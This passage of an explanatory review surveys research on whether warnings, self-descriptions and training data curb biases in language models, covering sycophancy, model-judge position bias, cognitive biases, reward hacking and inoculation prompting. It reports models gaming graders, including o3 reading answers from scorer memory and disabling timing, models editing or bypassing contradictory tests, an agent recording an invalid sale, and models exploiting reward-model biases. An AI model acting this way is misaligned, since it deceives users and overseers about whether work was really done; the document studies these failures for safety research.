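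The disputes shown to the copy labeled the parties "Person D" and "Person Q" instead of the user and an opponent. The models usually adopted the copy's verdict, and they were far less sycophantic than with any instruction alone. But they adopted the verdict more often when it favored the user. GPT-4.1 adopted 83% of verdicts for the user and 76% of those against. Qwen's rates were 94% and 89%, which are inconsistent with the paper's overall rate of 85%. The gap was not reliable for GPT-4.1 when the prompt told it not to be sycophantic, or for Qwen when the prompt told it to ignore which party was the user.

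The merits of the disputes cannot explain this gap, since the user appeared on both sides of each one. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they had an unbiased answer available and overrode it. The evidence does not establish this, because the label "my side" was still in the prompt and could have made an unfavorable verdict look weaker without the model representing that effect as favoritism. People do something similar when they trust a test more after scoring well on it.

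A developer could avoid the problem by giving the user the blinded verdict directly. This is reasonable when the user's identity should not affect the answer, as in these disputes. It works less well for personal advice, where the answer may rightly depend on who is asking. The method also takes longer and costs more, since the model has to answer at least twice.

### An instruction is not information

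The instruction "Do not be sycophantic" contains no information about how often or how strongly a model sides with users. Longer prompts also lack this information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) includes two that offer useful strategies but no facts about the model's past behavior. In one, the model is told to avoid being overly agreeable and to check a claim before agreeing with it. In the other, it is told to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and not to change an answer merely because the user objects.

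The sycophancy experiments therefore test whether a model follows a request more than whether it uses knowledge about itself. GPT-4.1's overcorrection shows why this difference matters, because the warning gave the direction of its bias but not the size.

Developers could give a model more specific information about when it tends to be sycophantic. Willison quotes figures that Anthropic published in 2026 on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. If a system prompt included these figures, the model could use them to see which topics need the most care, but not to identify which conversations about relationships were among the 25%.

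The information could also backfire. Telling a model "you often side with the user" might make it do so more, because the statement describes a character that the model could then play. Researchers could test this by including the model's true record in one set of prompts, a false record claiming the opposite bias in a second, and an instruction with no record in a third. If the model uses the information, the true and false records should shift its answers in opposite directions.

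The closest available evidence concerns a different task, judging whether steps of reasoning are correct. *LUCID* (2026) tests feedback built from a model's measured errors on that task. In one test, the model's judgments leaned 18.4 percentage points in one direction, and 71.2% of them were right. With feedback based on its errors on earlier steps, the lean on later steps fell to 8.8 points and accuracy rose to 78.8%. Feedback based on the full set of errors did hardly any better, at 8.5 points and 79.1%.

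Accuracy rose as the average bias shrank, which a uniform correction would not guarantee. If the lean is the difference between the rates of the two kinds of mistake, the figures imply that the more common kind fell from about 24% of judgments to 15%, while the opposite kind rose only from about 5% to 6%. In another test, feedback drawn from half the problems raised accuracy from 79.0% to 83.6% and left a lean of only 0.2 points.

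Measured feedback can therefore improve a model's judgments, at least in this task. The improvement may not come from the information alone, since feedback about errors can also suggest how to avoid them. Grading reasoning steps also has an answer key, so the errors can be counted. For sycophancy, a developer would have to build the record from paired disputes or blinded answers, and that record would measure how far the user's opinion had moved the model, not whether the model had been right.

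## Do warnings work on a model's other biases?

Language models also have biases that have little to do with pleasing the user. A model may prefer an answer because of where it appears, let an irrelevant number sway an estimate, or write software that passes a test without doing what the test is meant to check. Researchers have warned models about all of these. Some warnings had no measurable effect, but one stricter set of instructions cut cheating on software tests from 92% of tasks to 1%.

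### Warning a model judge

Developers often use a language model to grade or compare answers because human grading is slow and expensive. A model judge may favor an answer because it comes first or last, because it is longer, or because the judge wrote it.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, 2025) tested warnings on five models, two of them reasoning models. In one task, the models chose the better of two answers, and the researchers checked their choices against human preferences. In the other, the models answered chemistry questions with ten options. The researchers added a false claim to some prompts that either most people or an expert favored a wrong answer.

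They then tried three remedies. In the first, they used a system prompt to warn the model about specific biases, with lines such as "Don't let popular opinions sway your judgment". In the second, they told the model to check its reasoning for bias and adjust it, without naming any bias. In the third, they gave the model five worked examples of resisting each bias. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

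| False cue and task | No cue | Cue | Cue and warning | Cue and self-check | Cue and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, pairs of answers | 64% | 47% | 66% | 57% | 74% |
| Majority, chemistry | 50% | 50% | 48% | 58% | 54% |
| Expert, pairs of answers | 65% | 64% | 66% | 65% | 78% |
| Expert, chemistry | 55% | 39% | 53% | 55% | 51% |

In the two cases where the cue had clearly reduced accuracy, the warning restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. In the other two, the cue had done little harm on average, so there was little to recover.

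The worked examples raised accuracy on pairs of answers well above the level without any cue. Removing a bias should only restore accuracy to that level, so the extra gain is suspicious. The false cue always supported the wrong answer, so a judge could find the right one by rejecting whatever the majority or the expert favored. That habit would do harm in ordinary use, where experts are usually worth listening to. A fair test also needs cues that support the right answer. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), which tries to reduce the same biases through training, includes such a test for its trained models.

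The warning about position did not work. Wang and colleagues told the judges to pay equal attention to all options and that "First or last doesn't mean best". Before the warning, judges comparing two answers were right 70% of the time when the better answer came first and 74% when it came second. Afterwards the figures were 68% and 74%. In chemistry, the gap between the first and last positions went from 8 points to 9. (Another of the paper's tables puts the original gap for pairs of answers at 7 points instead of 4, so that gap may have narrowed slightly.)

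Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, found the same with three models that had much more position bias to remove. When they reversed the order of two answers, GPT-4o-mini kept choosing the same position in 30% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B in 56% and Qwen2.5 72B in 66%. They then told the models that the order was random and added "Do not let position influence judgment". With this warning, their measure of resistance to position bias fell by 0.9 percentage points.

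A judge can ignore a false claim about the majority more easily than an answer's position, because the claim is a sentence in the prompt that the judge can identify and leave out of its reasoning. Wang and colleagues inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers, which moved DeepSeek's models toward the later answer. They suspect that these models treat earlier text as reasoning and later text as the conclusion. If so, the later answer would simply look better to the judge, just as the attorney seemed arrogant to Ms. Green.

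### Swapping the answers instead

Wang and colleagues' warning also suggested that the judge shuffle the order of the answers "mentally". A developer can actually change the order by asking the judge twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and averaging the results.

Suppose the judge scores how much better answer A is than answer B, and its score is the difference in quality, *d*, plus a bias of size *p* toward whichever answer comes first. The score is *d* + *p* when A comes first and *d* − *p* when B does, so the average is *d*. If A is better by 2 points and the bias is 5, the two scores are 7 and −3. The judge prefers the first answer in both orders, but the average is 2, the true difference.

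Nobody needs to know the size or direction of *p* for this to work. A developer could swap the answers routinely without checking whether the judge has a position bias.

Averaging removes the bias completely only if the bias is equally strong in both orders. If it favors the first answer by 5 points when A is first and by 3 when B is first, the average is still 1 point too favorable to A. Many judges name a winner without giving a score, which leaves nothing to average. A developer can instead accept a verdict only when the same answer wins in both orders, but with Qwen as the judge, about two thirds of the pairs would be left undecided. The remaining verdicts would no longer depend on order, but they could still be wrong.

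Swapping requires more judgments as the number of answers grows. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), an earlier study of model judges, measured position bias by reordering sets of two, three and four answers. Four answers can appear in 24 orders, but repeatedly moving the first answer to the end gives four orders, including the original, in which each answer occupies every position once. Averaging over these four is enough to correct for the bias if it depends only on an answer's own position.

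Swapping the order of the answers does not correct biases about length or authorship, because it changes neither. Developers can hide the names of the models that wrote the answers, which should help if the judge favors a name, as GPT-4o did in Lehr and colleagues' experiments. But a judge may still favor answers in its own style, so a judge unrelated to the models it is grading would be safer. Wang and colleagues did not test warnings about length or authorship.

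### Anchoring, framing and overconfidence

Models also show biases that psychologists first documented in people. Echterhoff and colleagues tested models for anchoring and framing in 2024, and Huang and colleagues, reviewing that research, describe the framing effects as comparable to people's. In *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), Knipper, Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models on 220 scenarios covering eight biases. The models' answers were consistent with a bias 17.8 to 57.3% of the time.

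Not all of those answers were mistakes. In one of the researchers' examples, a model has to say which of two people is the therapist and which is the electrician. One wears overalls and the other wears dress clothes. The researchers count it as biased to pick the person in dress clothes as the therapist, but clothes are some evidence of a person's job.

Huang and colleagues tested an instruction to think carefully, use only the objective facts and evaluate all options fairly. Their scenarios covered 30 biases, including anchoring and framing. In one, the model plays a supply chain manager who reads that one company's tool recently failed, then estimates how likely another company's new diagnostic equipment is to fail. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the one the model gave without reading about the failed tool.

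Accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points on average. It rose from 17.7% to 24.3% for framing, but fell from 57.9% to 44.6% for the halo effect and from 42.8% to 21.8% for hyperbolic discounting, a form of present bias. Anchoring was not among the five biases that improved most or the five that worsened most, so its accuracy changed by between −11.6 and +4.5 points.

This does not necessarily mean the models became more biased. The researchers apparently compared these answers with ones the models had given without the instruction, so the change in wording alone could have made them match less often. Christian and Mazor's experiment on race and gender had the same problem. The news about the other company is also somewhat relevant, since a similar product's failure is a reason to worry. The instruction also didn't name a bias, so it was closer to asking the models to try hard, which had not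 helped Fischhoff's volunteers.

The extra text itself may also change a model's answers. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, measured nine biases in eight models under three conditions: with no earlier conversation, after a neutral message from the user, and after a message in which the user reasoned in a biased way. The neutral message raised average bias in seven of the eight models and lowered it in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the smallest Llama model, the average rose from 0.350 to 0.436 on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means strong bias.

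An experiment on warnings needs a comparison group that receives an equally long message about something else. Wang et al. and Huang et al. both compared warned models with models that had received no extra text, so some of the changes they found, in either direction, may have had little to do with what the warnings said.

Weerasekara and colleagues also found that five of the models were reliably less biased after the openly biased message than after the neutral one. They suggest that an obvious bias in the conversation triggers habits learned in training that suppress the bias. The content of the message hardly affected anchoring, however. As with the judges, an openly biased statement may be easier for a model to resist than a number that has already shaped its estimate.

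A developer can sometimes ask for a calculation instead of warning the model about framing. In another of Knipper and colleagues' examples, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and another has an 83% success rate. The second may sound better, but a model told to express both figures as survival rates compares 89% with 83%. For anchoring, it is simplest to leave the irrelevant number out of the prompt.

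More information can help too, but not with every bias. Knipper and colleagues wrote each scenario at five levels of detail, the last of which added true information about the situation. More detail reduced most biases. It reduced availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, by up to 14.9%. But it increased the tendency to blame people's character instead of their situation by up to 8.8%.

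Huang and colleagues list overconfidence among the biases in their "social" group, but their test for that group covered only stereotypes, so the 5.9-point improvement is not evidence that a warning reduces overconfidence. Researchers could test such a warning by comparing a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, before and after telling it that it is overconfident.

The warning could bring a model's average confidence closer to its accuracy without making its confidence on each answer more useful. Suppose a model says it is 90% sure of every answer and gets 70% right. If a warning leads it to say 70% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but a user still can't tell which answers to check. To help the user, the model would have to lower its confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which the confidence that models expressed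 in words was only weakly related to their accuracy.

### Passing the test without doing the work

A model can also take shortcuts on tasks that software grades automatically. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and developers strengthen whatever behavior earns a high score. If the model can earn that score in a way the developers did not intend, training may strengthen the shortcut. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. NIST, the US government's standards agency, notes that developers have to design training tasks carefully to prevent it.

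Unlike a biased judge, a model that takes a shortcut may know that its answer is not what the user wants. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). The model wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory, returned it, and stopped the system from timing the program properly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fit the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

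On another task, METR instructed o3 to solve the problem as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. It ran each version 20 times and found that the instructions had a "nearly negligible effect". o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

Twenty runs are too few to detect a moderate effect, such as a drop from 80% to 60%, and the instructions were tested on only one task. Elsewhere, o3 cheated in only 0.7% of runs across METR's largest set of tasks. On some tasks, it reliably judged its actions to be what the user wanted. But on the graphics task it could clearly recognize the problem when asked, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain its cheating there.

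Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, found that some instructions can greatly change how often models cheat on programming tasks. They took existing tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written description of what the program should do. For example, a description might imply that the right answer is 2 while a test requires 3. A program that follows the description must fail such a test, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

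In their loosest prompt, the researchers told the model to follow the description, pass all the tests and not modify them. Another version dropped the request to pass the tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of one set of short problems with both prompts, so the high rates did not come only from the explicit request to pass. In the strictest prompt, the researchers told the model to evaluate the tests critically and, if it found a flawed one, to stop and explain the flaw instead of writing code to get past it.

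They repeated the comparison on tasks from real software projects with many files, starting with a prompt similar to the one that didn't ask the model to pass the tests. They also tried a version of the strict prompt with an added command that let the model end the task and call for a human. The table shows how often the models cheated on tasks whose tests directly contradicted each other.

| Tasks and change | Model | Before | After |
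|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems, stricter prompt | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Short problems, stricter prompt | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Real software, stricter prompt | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Real software, stricter prompt | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Real software, command to call a human added | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Real software, command to call a human added | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strict prompt did not reliably change models' performance on the original short problems, so it does not seem to have made them stop when nothing was wrong. The command to call for a human slightly lowered performance on the original tasks. It also had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on OpenAI's models.

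The command helped partly because it ended the task. A model normally had up to ten attempts, and after each one it learned which tests it had failed, which encouraged cheating. Once it called for a human, it had no more chances to cheat.

Zhong and colleagues also reduced cheating without relying on instructions. When they hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models did worse on legitimate tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not change them avoided most of that decline. But a model could still write code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer.

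*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) extended this research beyond programming. In one of its eight settings, the model is a sales assistant that can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, the model must summarize several articles, one of which is missing, and a grader checks only that every summary exists and has the right format. Every leading model tested took shortcuts in most of the settings. Telling a model not to exploit a specific feature of the task, or allowing it to give up, substantially reduced the shortcuts but did not eliminate them.

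More reasoning did not help either. All six models tested at different levels of reasoning effort took more shortcuts at high effort than at low effort, though the difference was uncertain for three. Longer reasoning may help a model detect that it is about to cheat, but it may also help the model find more ways to cheat.

### Why some warnings worked

A warning is more likely to work if the model can detect what it is supposed to resist. This may explain why judges could ignore a false claim about the majority but not the order of the answers. It doesn't explain the cheating, because o3 recognized that its plan was not what the user wanted. GPT-5 apparently recognized most of the contradictory tests too, since it called for a human so often once it could, although it may sometimes have done so only because it was stuck.

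Telling the model to do something specific, so that it can check whether it has done it, also seems to help, but a prohibition may not be enough. "Do not modify the tests" is easy to check, yet on the real software tasks with contradictory tests, modifying them made up more than 79% of the Claude models' cheating. The instruction to stop and explain the flaw is just as easy to check, and it also gives the model another way to finish. If the model is only told not to cheat, it still has no honest way to complete the task, and it can still pass the tests by cheating.

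The effect of training is harder to separate from that of ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In each pair, the later model took more shortcuts, by 32 to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. All of these models had trained on programming problems, so the difference fits the idea that training had rewarded similar behavior. But some of the earlier models were not skilled enough to get as far as cheating, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability.

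A warning against a habit that training rewarded has to counteract that training, which may be why METR's short instructions had so little effect. But whether training rewarded a habit does not alone determine whether a warning works. GPT-5 had presumably also trained on programming tasks with automatic tests, yet the strict prompt nearly eliminated its cheating on short problems. Position bias persisted despite two separate warnings, even though developers have no obvious reason to reward it.

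These experiments used different models and tasks, and none varied all three factors independently. Given the same strict instruction, GPT-5 cheated on 1% of short problems and 54% of real software tasks, so task difficulty may matter as much as the wording of the warning.

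## What happens when a model is taught about its flaw in training?

The text used in training helps form a model's habits, while a warning in a prompt comes after they have formed. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of documents. If many of those documents describe AI assistants that flatter their users, the model learns to predict flattery from an assistant. It may then produce flattery when a developer later has it write the assistant's side of a conversation.

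This can happen even if the documents complain about flattery. People who read that stereotyping is common also expressed more stereotypes, but a reader can at least treat a complaint as a reason to behave differently. Pretraining does not include that step; it adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better, whatever the writer intended.

### From description to behavior

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can act on a description of a behavior without seeing an example. They invented seven chatbots, each with one habit, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". Then they gave it Pangolin's name and a question in English. The model passed if it replied in German. The prompt did not mention German, and the model could not reason in writing before it replied.

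When the researchers fine-tuned the model on a single sentence about each chatbot, repeated 300 times, it performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, a difference they attributed to noise. When they used 300 different wordings instead, it succeeded 17% of the time. Larger models acted on the descriptions more often, but even the smallest could learn to recite them.

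The description mattered much more once the researchers rewarded the habit. They trained a smaller model, Meta's LLaMA-7B, to write movie reviews as Pangolin, using this score:

score = positivity of the review (from 0 to 1) + 10 if the review is in German

A model that had read about Pangolin soon wrote 88% of its reviews in German, and its average score reached 9.16. A model that had read the same material without the sentences about Pangolin never discovered the bonus and scored about 0.95. Afterwards, the first model also tended to answer in German under other chatbots' names, so the habit no longer depended on the description that had led to it.

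### Documents about reward hacking

In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test with a real flaw, reward hacking. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, they had a model write two large sets of documents, one in which Claude often reward hacks and one in which it never does. The documents discussed the behavior but contained no examples of it.

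The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited cheating. One task asked for a persuasive review of a phone, where a model could exaggerate the features and leave out reported faults. The largest model reward hacked in 4.7% of responses before this training. The rate rose to 9.1% after training on the documents in which Claude cheats and fell to 3.5% after training on the documents in which it does not. For a smaller model, Haiku, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% or fell to 2.9%, depending on the set. For each of two other models, the rate changed in the expected direction with only one of the sets.

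Both sets mentioned reward hacking about equally often, so the topic alone does not explain why they had opposite effects on cheating. But the topic did have some influence. The share of responses in which the largest model reasoned about how to earn reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after training on the first set and to 2.2% after training on the second, even though the Claude in the second set never cheats.

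The documents also affected sycophancy. After light training on answer format, Haiku answered political questions from users who had described their politics. Its answers agreed with the users' views more often if it had been trained on the first set of documents, and less often if it had been trained on the second.

Further training weakened these effects. After Hu and colleagues trained the models on a wide range of example answers, as Anthropic does for its products, the documents no longer reliably affected political sycophancy. Some effects remained after reinforcement learning but were much smaller. The researchers call the work preliminary, and they used a large amount of text, about 150 million tokens (words or parts of words) in the first set and 92 million in the second.

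Suppose a developer finds that its model reward hacks and adds accurate reports of this to the next version's training text. Those reports would resemble the first set more than the second, so on this evidence they could make reward hacking somewhat more common, at least until later training reduced it.

### Learning a grader's biases

A model can also learn about flaws in the system that grades it. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train a chatbot. If the reward model has a bias, the chatbot can score higher by catering to that bias.

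Marks and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, taught a model about the supposed biases of reward models, and it came to exploit them, including some it had not practiced exploiting. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on documents describing 52 biases. One supposed bias is that reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense.

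Next, they collected several replies to each of many requests and scored each reply by how many of the biases it exploited. They trained the model to prefer high-scoring replies to low-scoring ones. They kept five biases out of this stage by removing any request or reply that involved them. Finally, they tested the model on requests where exploiting a bias would be obviously inappropriate, such as a question about how to make Caesar dressing.

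After the preference training, the model exploited both the biases it had practiced and the five held-out ones more often. It could have learned about the held-out biases only from the documents, assuming the filter had worked. The training pairs had apparently taught it a general habit of giving responses that reward models rate highly, and the documents had taught it which features earn high ratings.

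Sheshadri and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on only the high-scoring replies, without the low-scoring ones for comparison. This version exploited the practiced biases more, but exploited the held-out ones less than it had after training on the documents. They suspect that their filter missed some replies where the model passed up a chance to exploit a held-out bias, and that training on these taught it not to. Both versions had trained on the same documents, so the difference between them came from how the researchers used the examples.

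This experiment only indirectly tests what happens when a model learns about its own bias, because the biases belonged to the grader and the training rewarded the model for exploiting them. But it shows that the same information can help or harm depending on what the rest of the training encourages. A model trained to correct for a grader's preferences could have used the same documents to leave chocolate out of the dressing.

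### Pretraining on stories about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of including descriptions of AI from the start of training. They pretrained four versions of a fairly small model (6.9 billion weights) on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one version on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems facing difficult choices, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems in one version's documents behaved badly, for instance by deceiving people or resisting shutdown, while those in the other's behaved well.

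The researchers then gave each version 4,174 scenarios, including some about sycophancy, and asked it to choose between a good action and a bad one. About two thirds of the scenarios were similar to situations covered in the invented documents. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
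| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about bad behavior had a small effect that did not extend to new scenarios. The model chose the bad action 51% of the time, but random choice would produce 50%, so this does not show a learned preference for it. Documents about good behavior had a much larger effect, which extended to scenarios they did not cover. Adding them also worked better than removing discussion of AI, even though the model trained on them was also trained on all the ordinary text about dangerous AI.

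Choosing between two written options is easier than behaving well over a long task, so these percentages may exaggerate how much the documents would improve a working assistant. But the benefit persisted after further training. Tice and colleagues gave all four versions the same example conversations and preference training, then prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the first group of scenarios, the version trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text.

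The version trained on documents about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, although it had started out worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad behavior may be easier to train out of it. If so, describing a flaw could make later correction more effective, even though the description doesn't correct the flaw itself. But the finding was unexpected, and the researchers found that some other ways of adding such documents left the model worse after the same kind of training.

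### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Two papers from October 2025 describe a technique that seems at first to do the opposite of a warning. In inoculation prompting, a developer has training examples that show a bad habit, perhaps because nobody can afford to correct them all. The developer:

1. adds an instruction to each training prompt that asks for the bad habit
2. fine-tunes the model on the examples, leaving the answers unchanged
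3. removes the instruction when people start using the model.

Without the instruction, the finished model shows the habit less than it would have after ordinary training on the same examples.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on math answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model picked up both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

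They explain this by how surprising the answers are. Training changes a model more when it gave the correct next words a low probability. When there are only two possible replies, training on one raises its log-odds in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave it. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 10% of the time, but 90% of the time if the prompt asks it to. An example of agreement then pushes the model toward agreeing nine times as strongly under the ordinary prompt (1 − *p* = 0.9) as under the prompt with the request (1 − *p* = 0.1), because the request already makes agreement likely.

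If this is right, the instruction should work only when it makes the model more likely to show the habit, and several results support that. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions that produced more of the bad behavior before training generally prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they examined. Tan and colleagues taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, and the prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar test with a character who writes in capitals had a weaker effect.

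The instruction can also describe the flaw as the model's own. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes become harmful in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this by adding to the training examples a prompt that described the model as one whose code often contains a subtle error. A nearly identical prompt that didn't mention the error did not help. Describing a flaw can therefore limit the harm when the model reads the description alongside examples of the flaw, but descriptions alone made the flaw more common in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

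Wichers and colleagues tested the technique on sycophancy. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the model praises the user, agrees and works through the problem. The user was always right in training, but the model learned to agree with users who were wrong too. Most of the added instructions telling the model that the user was correct reduced this sycophancy on these problems and on other tasks. Most also slightly reduced the model's accuracy on the divisor problems.

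They compared this with leaving the training as it was and warning the finished model, in its prompt, that the user might be wrong. The best of seven such warnings reduced sycophancy only slightly. So for this small model, which had just learned the habit, changing what it learned from the examples worked better than warning it afterwards.

However, the wording mattered a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Instructions to praise the user reduced later praise but mostly did not reduce false agreement. A developer would therefore have to measure the effect of each wording.

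### Where the behavior comes back

Inoculation ties a habit to a kind of prompt rather than removing it from the model, and other prompts can bring it back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), by Dubiński and colleagues, reports experiments in which the habit returned under prompts similar to the inoculation, harmless prompts and even prompts with the opposite meaning. Prompts brought back more of the habit when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation had produced.

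In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models learned to associate bad behavior with an invented word for a kind of quarantine. On questions like those in training, they scored 0.21 for misaligned behavior under the default prompt. The score rose to 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox, 0.43 when it mentioned a simulation and 0.51 when it mentioned a quarantine. Even a negated version of the original instruction often brought out the behavior. Similarly, a user who writes "don't just agree with me" might bring back sycophancy in an inoculated model that had learned to associate it with talk of agreement, though nobody appears to have tested that sentence.

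Inoculation can also prevent a model from learning what the developer wants it to learn. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares several methods on training data that mix a wanted trait with an unwanted one. The table shows the results for two models, Qwen and OLMo, on a sports task.

| Where the developer adds the request | Unwanted trait (0 to 1), Qwen | Wanted trait, Qwen | Unwanted trait (0 to 1), OLMo | Wanted trait, OLMo |
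|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.887 | 89.7% | 0.425 | 49.5% |
| Every example | 0.285 | 19.3% | 0.424 | 25.8% |
| Only the bad examples | 0.137 | 96.2% | 0.244 | 48.5% |

Adding the request to every example made Qwen lose most of the wanted trait. It made OLMo lose about half, without reducing the unwanted trait at all. Adding the request only to the bad examples worked better for both models, but the developer has to know which examples are bad. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests the effect of mistakes in identifying them in six settings, one of them sycophancy. The more bad examples the researchers missed, the more of the unwanted trait remained in the finished model. Mislabeling good examples as bad did much less harm.

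### Training on corrected answers

A developer who can produce good answers can train a model on them without describing its flaw. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) built such training examples automatically from public datasets that label short texts, for instance by marking "this movie is great" as positive. They turned each label into a claim that was either true or false and added an invented professor who agreed or disagreed with it. The model had to answer correctly whatever the professor thought, and none of the examples mentioned sycophancy.

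They first removed every claim that the model got wrong when the prompt included no professor. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, the right answer looks random to it, and it can't learn from the example to rely on the truth instead of the user. Without this step, one of the larger models behaved erratically after training.

Fine-tuning Google's Flan-PaLM models on these examples took between 20 minutes and six hours. The models then repeated the user's view 4.7 to 10.0% less often on questions of opinion, such as political ones. The change was modest, but it extended to a kind of question not covered in the training, which had included only claims with a correct answer.

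The effect on arithmetic was larger. Before training, the models rejected false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, but accepted them if the user did. Afterwards, the larger models rejected nearly all of them even when the user agreed, though the training had contained no mathematics. Every sum in this test was false, so a model that had learned to contradict everyone would also have done well. Some of the invented professors in the training examples were right, which makes it less likely that the models learned to do this. The smallest model got worse and accepted every false sum, perhaps because it could not reliably distinguish true training claims from false ones.

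In 2024, Chua and colleagues introduced a more general method called bias-augmented consistency training. The developer adds biasing information to a question and trains the model to give the same answer it gives without that information. The developer doesn't need to know the correct answer, but the model keeps any error it makes without the added information. If that information should affect the answer, as when a user supplies good evidence, the training teaches the model to ignore it.

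*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies the method to the weakness in inoculation, in effect treating the inoculation prompt as another source of bias. The researchers take an inoculated model, put the request for bad behavior back into the prompt, and train the model to respond as it would have without the request.

### Does the correction carry over to other biases?

Wei and colleagues showed that a correction can extend to new subjects. Extending it to new biases may be harder, because a model that has learned to ignore a professor's opinion could still favor whichever answer comes first.

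Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, looked for a common cause inside the models. They tested five small chat models, and the pretrained version of each, for seven biases from a collection by Chua and colleagues. These include cases where a user suggests a wrong answer and cases where the prompt makes it look as if the model has already chosen one. In four of the five families, the pretrained version abandoned a correct answer for the suggested one less than 4% as often as the chat version. In the fifth, Qwen, the pretrained version did so more often than the chat version. Most of the susceptibility therefore seems to come from the training that turns pretrained models into assistants, though part of the gap could exist because the pretrained versions had fewer correct answers to abandon.

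For each bias, the researchers compared a chat model's internal activity when it gave in with its activity when it resisted. The average difference gave a direction, which they subtracted while the model was answering. This corrected 7 to 20% of the errors the biases had caused, compared with under 5% for a random direction. The directions for the seven biases overlapped clearly only in Qwen, and the overlap in Llama and OLMo was not statistically reliable, so a single correction might not reduce all seven. In Llama, the directions for a user's suggestion and for a supposed earlier answer were partly opposed, so subtracting one could strengthen the other bias.

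Transfer through training is still possible, because training can change a model in many ways at once. But developers have to check for it with each bias and each model.

Training on corrected data can also reverse a bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on math answers of different lengths. An older model preferred long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove that preference, penalized long answers and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Fein and colleagues could reduce the length bias by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activity, much as Gupta and colleagues had done in chat models. Sycophancy was hard to correct this way. A chatbot trained with a reward model that still favors sycophancy could therefore become sycophantic again, even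 after its developer had trained it on better examples.

### Descriptions or examples?

In these experiments, describing a flaw did not correct it. In Hu and colleagues' study, the descriptions made the flaw more common, and in Sheshadri and colleagues' study, they supplied the details for a habit that the training pairs rewarded. Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy with examples alone, without describing it to the models.

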